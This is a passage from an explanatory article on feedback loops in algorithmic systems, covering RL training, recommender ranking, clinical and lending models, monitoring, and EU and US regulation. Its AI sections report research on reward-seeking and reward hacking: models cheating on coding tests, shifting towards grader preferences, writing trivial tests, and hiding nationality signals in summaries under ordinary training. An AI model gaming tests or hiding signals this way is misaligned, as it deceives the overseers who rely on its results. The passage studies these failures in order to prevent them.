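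The numbers for broken promises call for some caution, since both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than before, probably because so many of the documents discussed honesty. The strength of the trend also varied between the coding tests. In a further comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

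vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the finding with the open model OLMo 3, using versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the failed replication does not reveal what o3 had that OLMo 3 lacked. It does show that reinforcement learning with a grader doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking.

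The o3 results support the weak form, because the aim that grew was the one the feedback rewarded. They count against the strong form, because the tendency was weak at one stage of the run and powerful later in the same run. They cannot establish that greater capability caused the increase, because the later version had also received much more feedback.

### Why traits spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and published on 3 December 2026, examines the more general problem of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures responsible. Researchers could use these measurements to test arguments about the causes, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

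*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

To illustrate the hypothesis with a simplified calculation, suppose that a model knows a separate trick for each environment, and that each trick starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. In each environment, reward-seeking and that environment's trick work equally well, and each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that works in that round. After 20 rounds in one environment, the trick is still 1,000 times as common, because both weights have doubled 20 times. If the 20 rounds are spread over 20 environments, reward-seeking's weight still doubles 20 times but each trick's doubles only once, so reward-seeking ends up about 500 times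 as common as any of the tricks.

One reader of *Physics of RL* objects that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, works in many environments. Varied training should therefore teach useful general skills as well as reward-seeking, and the toy model alone cannot predict how much of each a real model will acquire.

A model's traits before reinforcement learning also affect the result. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model that already behaves in a certain way tries that behaviour more often, so training has more chances to reward it. Two models with different habits could therefore turn out differently under identical feedback.

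Chance may be enough to make identical models diverge. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had the small model Qwen3.5-2B rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used these ratings as its reward. The experiment had 60 runs, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the rating. Every run started with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but all 60 ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to say that its answer deserved full marks.

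Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project. The ratings changed along with the model, so the runs soon stopped receiving the same rewards. But each set of 30 runs shared a feedback design, and under the strong form of the claim, that should have determined the outcome.

Apollo Research uses its framework to look for the causes of a trait's spread in the pressures of training, which partly supports the feedback side of the argument. The toy models offer less support for the stronger claim that feedback alone decides how a system fails. If a trait's spread depends on how common it was at the start and how varied the training is, a developer cannot predict the result from the reward alone.

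### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would vary feedback and capability independently. Suppose a developer trains a small and a large model to write software. Half of the models of each size earn reward for passing tests that they can read, and the other half earn it from users' ratings. The possible results might look like this:

| | Small model, readable tests | Large model, readable tests | Small model, user ratings | Large model, user ratings |
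|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone decides | Cheats on tests | Cheats on tests | Flatters users | Flatters users |
| Capability alone decides | Makes honest mistakes | Deceives its grader | Makes honest mistakes | Deceives its grader |
| Both matter | Makes honest mistakes | Cheats on tests | Makes honest mistakes | Flatters users |

The existing evidence makes the last row the most likely. Rosu and Wang started with the same model, changed the feedback, and got a different failure. Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability and found that more capable agents used exploits that weaker ones had missed. Krueger and colleagues came closest to varying both feedback and capability, but only in very simple environments.

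The experiment would have to set each model's capability before reinforcement learning began, for instance by using models from one family that differ only in size. Early and late versions from a single run, which the o3 study compared, differ in both capability and the amount of feedback they have received. All the models should receive the same number of training rounds. Each combination would need dozens of runs, because Zhong's results suggest that a single run could be misleading. The people who classify the failures should not know which combination produced them.

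The hardest test of the strong form would use a third, larger model. Before training it, the researchers would predict its failures from those of the two smaller models with the same feedback. If the larger model found a new kind of exploit, the strong form would be wrong, even if the two smaller models had failed in the same way.

Exogenous feedback would be the hardest part to include. Writers, loan applicants and rival firms may take months to adapt to an algorithm. In a laboratory, researchers would have to simulate these responses based on their own assumptions about how people behave.

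## Designing feedback to prevent harm

Developers can redesign a system's feedback even if they can't predict everything a more capable model will do with it. They can change the data fed back to the system, the goal it pursues, how far ahead it plans, or how fast it responds. Fixing one of these may not fix problems caused by the others. For example, a bank that approves some loans at random can learn whether applicants it would normally refuse repay them, but this does not stop high interest rates from causing defaults.

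### Data that the algorithm did not choose

Suppose a bank's model would refuse 20,000 people a year, and the bank lends to a random 2% of them anyway. It then has repayment records for 400 people it would otherwise have refused. If 40% of them default, the bank knows the default rate among applicants the model would refuse to within about five percentage points. When it retrains the model, it counts each of these borrowers 50 times, because each represents 50 people. The repair to the urn model of policing also uses reweighting.

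If a default loses $1,000 and a repaid loan earns $150, these 400 loans cost the bank $124,000. It could spend less by choosing the applicants it knows least about, as the exploring model did in the hiring study. But then it would no longer know each applicant's chance of selection, which it needs for the reweighting. Random exploration is also not an option for some decisions. A court cannot release dangerous defendants, and a doctor cannot withhold a treatment that works, just to collect better data.

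A comparison group that isn't exposed to the algorithm shows what happens without it. For medical models, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign whole units, hospitals or teams to use the model or not. Randomising individual patients could make the comparison less clear, because a doctor who has seen many predictions may change how they treat all patients, including those in the comparison group.

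Randomizing wards instead of individual patients requires a larger trial, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes and each adds less information. With m patients per ward and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. For 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02, that is about three times as many. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and that a model may be out of date by the time a trial ends.

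A comparison group is also useless if the algorithm's effects reach it, as may have happened in the Los Angeles policing trial and in experiments with chronological feeds. To measure how a ranking changes what people write, a platform would have to randomise whole countries or language communities, of which there are few.

### Predictions for each treatment

An ordinary prognostic model predicts a patient's outcome if they are treated as similar patients were in the past. *Prediction under intervention* instead estimates the outcome under each treatment the doctor could choose.

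In the earlier example of 200 patients, survival in group B was 40% with treatment and 15% without it. Survival in group A was 60% with treatment, and we can suppose it would be 55% without it. If the hospital can treat only 100 patients and follows an ordinary model, it treats group A, which has the better outlook, and 75 patients survive. A model that predicts survival both with and without treatment shows that treatment adds 5 percentage points in group A and 25 in group B. Treating group B instead saves 20 more people. These predictions also stay correct when the hospital changes whom it treats.

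The best data for such a model come from randomised trials. Hospital records can mislead, because doctors tend to treat the patients who need it most. In this invented example, the treatment helps everyone but appears to be harmful:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 patients, 50% survive | 20 patients, 30% survive |
| Mildly ill | 20 patients, 90% survive | 80 patients, 80% survive |
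| Overall survival in the records | 58% | 70% |
| Overall survival after weighting | 70% | 55% |

The last row weights each patient by one divided by the chance of receiving the treatment they got. A treated patient with mild illness counts five times and a treated patient with severe illness 1.25 times, so both columns describe the same mix of patients.

This correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. It also fails if a hospital never treats a certain kind of patient, because no weight can replace missing cases. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore consider the method promising but not always feasible. The least desirable approach, they say, is to use an ordinary model and hope that feedback won't matter much.

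### Goals other than clicks

To rank posts by users' considered judgement, a platform can ask some users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and rank by the predictions. Answers are much scarcer than clicks, and the people who give them may not be typical. Timing also matters. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings were explicit judgements, but users gave them right after a reply, when flattery is still pleasant and bad advice has not yet done damage.

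When Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter feeds by stated preference, anger fell, but mostly because posts from the other political side disappeared. *Bridging* addresses this problem by favouring posts that people on different sides approve of. Suppose 60% of users belong to one group and 40% to another. The first post below attacks the smaller group, and the second does not:

| | Approval in larger group | Approval in smaller group | Overall approval | Lower of the two groups |
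|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking post | 90% | 10% | 58% | 10% |
| Moderate post | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Ranking posts by overall approval can put one side's attack on the other at the top, while ranking them by approval on the side that likes them less can put the same attack at the bottom. The second rule also gives writers less reason to produce attacks. However, a post can be popular on both sides and still be false, and the platform has to decide which groups count.

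*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternatives to platforms' default rankings in a field experiment with 9,386 adult social media users, recruited between July and October 2024. A control group kept the default. One alternative used Google's experimental measures of bridging qualities, and another also subtracted scores for negative qualities. A third replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that were both civic and bridging. The study reports that polarization fell without a loss of engagement, and that there was a statistically significant effect on users' positive experiences.

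This experiment is better evidence than a simulation, and it weakens the objection that a less divisive feed must drive users away. The effect may still be small, because with two groups of 4,700 people, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is enough for statistical significance. The experiment changed what participants saw but not what writers gained from the default ranking, so it could not test whether bridging leads people to write differently.

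### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A system that plans ahead can accept a loss now to set up a gain later, as the simulated recommender did when it polarized its users. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a way to remove this incentive, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Training reinforces each action only for its own reward, not for rewards that come later. To preserve useful foresight, an overseer estimates how much each action will help in future, without waiting to see how it turns out, and adds that estimate to the action's reward.

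In one of their test tasks, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps:

1. It wrote tests for the program and earned reward if they were valid and correct.
2. It wrote the program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed.

The reward for the first step ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, which left a loophole. For a program that recognises prime numbers, the model could write tests that use only primes. Those tests would be correct, but a program that always answers "yes" would pass them all.

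Suppose that a model earns 0.9 in the first step whether it writes varied tests or trivial ones, and that its reward in the second step is the share of those tests its program passes, which is 60% for varied tests and 100% for trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, giving 1.5 for varied tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it trains the model to write trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is the same for both, so it does not push the model towards trivial tests.

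In the experiment, the model learned under ordinary training to write tests that all had the same answer. It scored well on them, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. Both methods used the same rewards, and MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to notice it.

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, and under ordinary training the model learned to convey it through the summary's tone. MONA prevented this when approval came from a judgement of the summary itself. But when approval depended on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, the model again hid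 signals of nationality in it.

A useful overseer may also be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined a third task, a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original team's data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases. MONA with a perfect overseer led to none, and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run also had no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million.

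MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated consequences of a reply, but this would bring outcomes back into the reward. MONA would also stop a system from learning good strategies that people cannot recognise in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the risks were still limited. That advice may be out of date, since GPT-5.6 Sol later cheated over several steps in METR's test.

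### No credit for influencing the user

A recommender could instead keep its long horizon but get no credit for clicks it gains by changing users' tastes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this by calculating the reward as if those tastes had developed as they would under a default policy.

In the earlier example, showing a right-wing post lost 0.3 clicks immediately and added 0.05 clicks to every left-wing post that followed. The new objective doesn't count those later gains, so the system has no incentive to show the post. The system can still adapt if the user's taste changes for some other reason.

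Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the idea in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation. Applying the idea reduced the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

Some drift remained under the new objective because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to influence people is therefore not enough if giving them what they want also changes them in harmful ways, for instance if the articles a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. The method also requires estimating how tastes would have developed under the default policy, which experiments cannot do beyond a single step without further assumptions.

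### Slower loops and circuit breakers

A rate limit restricts how much a system can change in one round. At the booksellers' gain of 1.2684, a price of $134.97 passes $1,000 after nine daily rounds. If neither program could raise its price by more than 5% a day, that would take 42 days. The limit would give a person more time to notice the amplifying feedback, but would not remove it. A fixed maximum price would stop the climb, although the seller would have to raise the maximum if the book became worth more than that.

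Correcting less often can also stabilise a system that works from old information. If the late controller in the earlier example acted only every second step, it would measure the full effect of each correction before making the next. At k = 1.5, each correction would then halve the error instead of producing growing swings. The equivalent for a retrained model is to wait for the outcomes from the last version before retraining it again.

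Farina and Perdomo show that a developer can stabilise a model with relatively few deployments, but a stable model may still be harmful. Infrequent updates also have a drawback, because patients and treatments change while the model stays the same.

A *circuit breaker* stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit. One example is the five-second trading pause in the 2010 flash crash. The developer of a circuit breaker has to choose what it measures, where to set the limit, and who may restart the system. A limit that is too tight interrupts legitimate activity, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. Circuit breakers also miss harm that involves no sudden change, such as two pricing programs keeping prices steady but too high.

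### Detecting a loop in use

Monitoring accuracy alone is not enough to detect a feedback loop, because a harmful prognostic model can seem to improve and a useful warning system can seem to get worse. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest also recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and the predicted events rarely occur, the apparent false alarms may be events that treatment prevented. This pattern doesn't prove that treatment worked, since the patients might have stayed well without it.

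A randomised rollout gives stronger evidence. A bank could separate the effect of a feedback loop from that of the first deployment by randomly dividing its branches into three groups. One group uses no model, one keeps the first model unchanged, and one retrains its model only on that group's data. In the biased-coin example, the comparison would show that the first model raised the riskier group's default rate by three percentage points and that retraining added another 1.3.

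Detecting small effects requires large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting the three-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 4,100 borrowers in each group. For the 1.3-point difference, it would need about 22,000. It would need still more if borrowers at the same branch had similar outcomes. A company could easily run a trial large enough to detect the effect of a first deployment but too small to detect the effect of the loop.

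The outcome should come from records that the algorithm doesn't shape. A police department could use victim surveys instead of arrest records, and a platform could survey people who have stopped using it as well as current users. Mortality is a safer measure than a diagnosis that doctors make only after an alert, because an algorithm may affect how many patients die but usually doesn't affect whether a death is recorded.

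Before the rollout, the team should write down which result would end the rollout and who has the authority to end it. Otherwise, people with a stake in the system can keep finding reasons to wait for more data. The stopping rule also has to account for repeated checks. A team that tests a harmless system five times at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 1% level for each check keeps the total below 5%, but real harm then takes longer to detect.

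### Reward Reports

Developers often publish a *model card*, a document that describes a model's intended use and its performance at one point in time. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a series of model cards would miss the effects of feedback. They propose a Reward Report that developers keep updating while the system is in use. According to the original proposal in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, it records:

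- which types of feedback the system uses
- which performance measures the designers considered
- why they chose the system's observations, actions and rewards
- what would require them to revise the report.

The later paper adds the reasons for using a particular learning method and the evidence that would challenge the designers' assumptions. A video platform might write that it rewards viewing time because it expects satisfied users to watch more. It could then commit to reviewing that choice if viewing time rises while satisfaction in surveys falls, which would let an outsider check the assumption.

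Gilbert and colleagues wrote example Reward Reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. They also set up a public collection that others could add to. No large company appears to use Reward Reports routinely, and no study appears to have tested whether they reduce harm. Writing a report would cost little compared with running a trial, but a report can only describe the loops its writers have thought of.

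### Feedback loops in European and American law

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. The European Commission's *Article 15* page describes the risk as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Developers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

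This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes are in force. The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Article 15(4) applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
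| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves the wording of Article 15(4) unchanged but exempts systems in use before these dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For regulated products, the Commission may also limit these duties if other EU law gives equivalent protection.

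Another new provision, Article 4a, allows more companies to process sensitive personal data to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", but does not require them to look for it.

Article 15(4)'s rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after deployment, so it misses some loops that cause harm. A fixed prognostic model can still lead doctors to withhold treatment, and fixed pricing rules can still drive each other's prices up. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out ordinary social media ranking. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies broader legal problems in Article 15, including the difficulty of putting its robustness requirements into practice.

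Since December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration has had explicit legal authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a developer specified at the first assessment.

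A plan for updating a clinical prediction model could require evidence from a comparison group before each update. But if it only required the new version to match the old one's accuracy on recent patients, a self-fulfilling model could pass every time. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments affect a model's later performance.

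### When regulation becomes part of the loop

Companies and users adapt to rules just as they adapt to algorithms. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that regulation based on categories of risk often moves harm elsewhere. A company may comply by splitting up a system or shifting risky work to a less regulated partner, while the harm continues. Article 15(4) could create such an incentive. A developer might replace a system that learns continuously with a new fixed version every month and argue that no version continues to learn, even though almost the same data would feed back into the system as before.

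Paz offers no data on how often this happens, but Matias and Wright describe a case. In 2012 Instagram responded to campaigners by restricting searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. The people promoting this content adapted and gained popularity. Neither the campaigners nor Instagram had reliable evidence beforehand about what would work.

A single failed rule does not show that regulation usually backfires. Paz recommends simulating a rule before adopting it and revising it as evidence comes in. A simulation would depend on assumptions about how companies respond, so regulators would also need to compare real outcomes with and without the rule. They could introduce it in some regions or sectors before others, and measure harm both inside and outside the regulated area. If self-harm content fell on one platform and rose by the same amount on another, a regulator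 that watched only the first would wrongly count the rule as a success.
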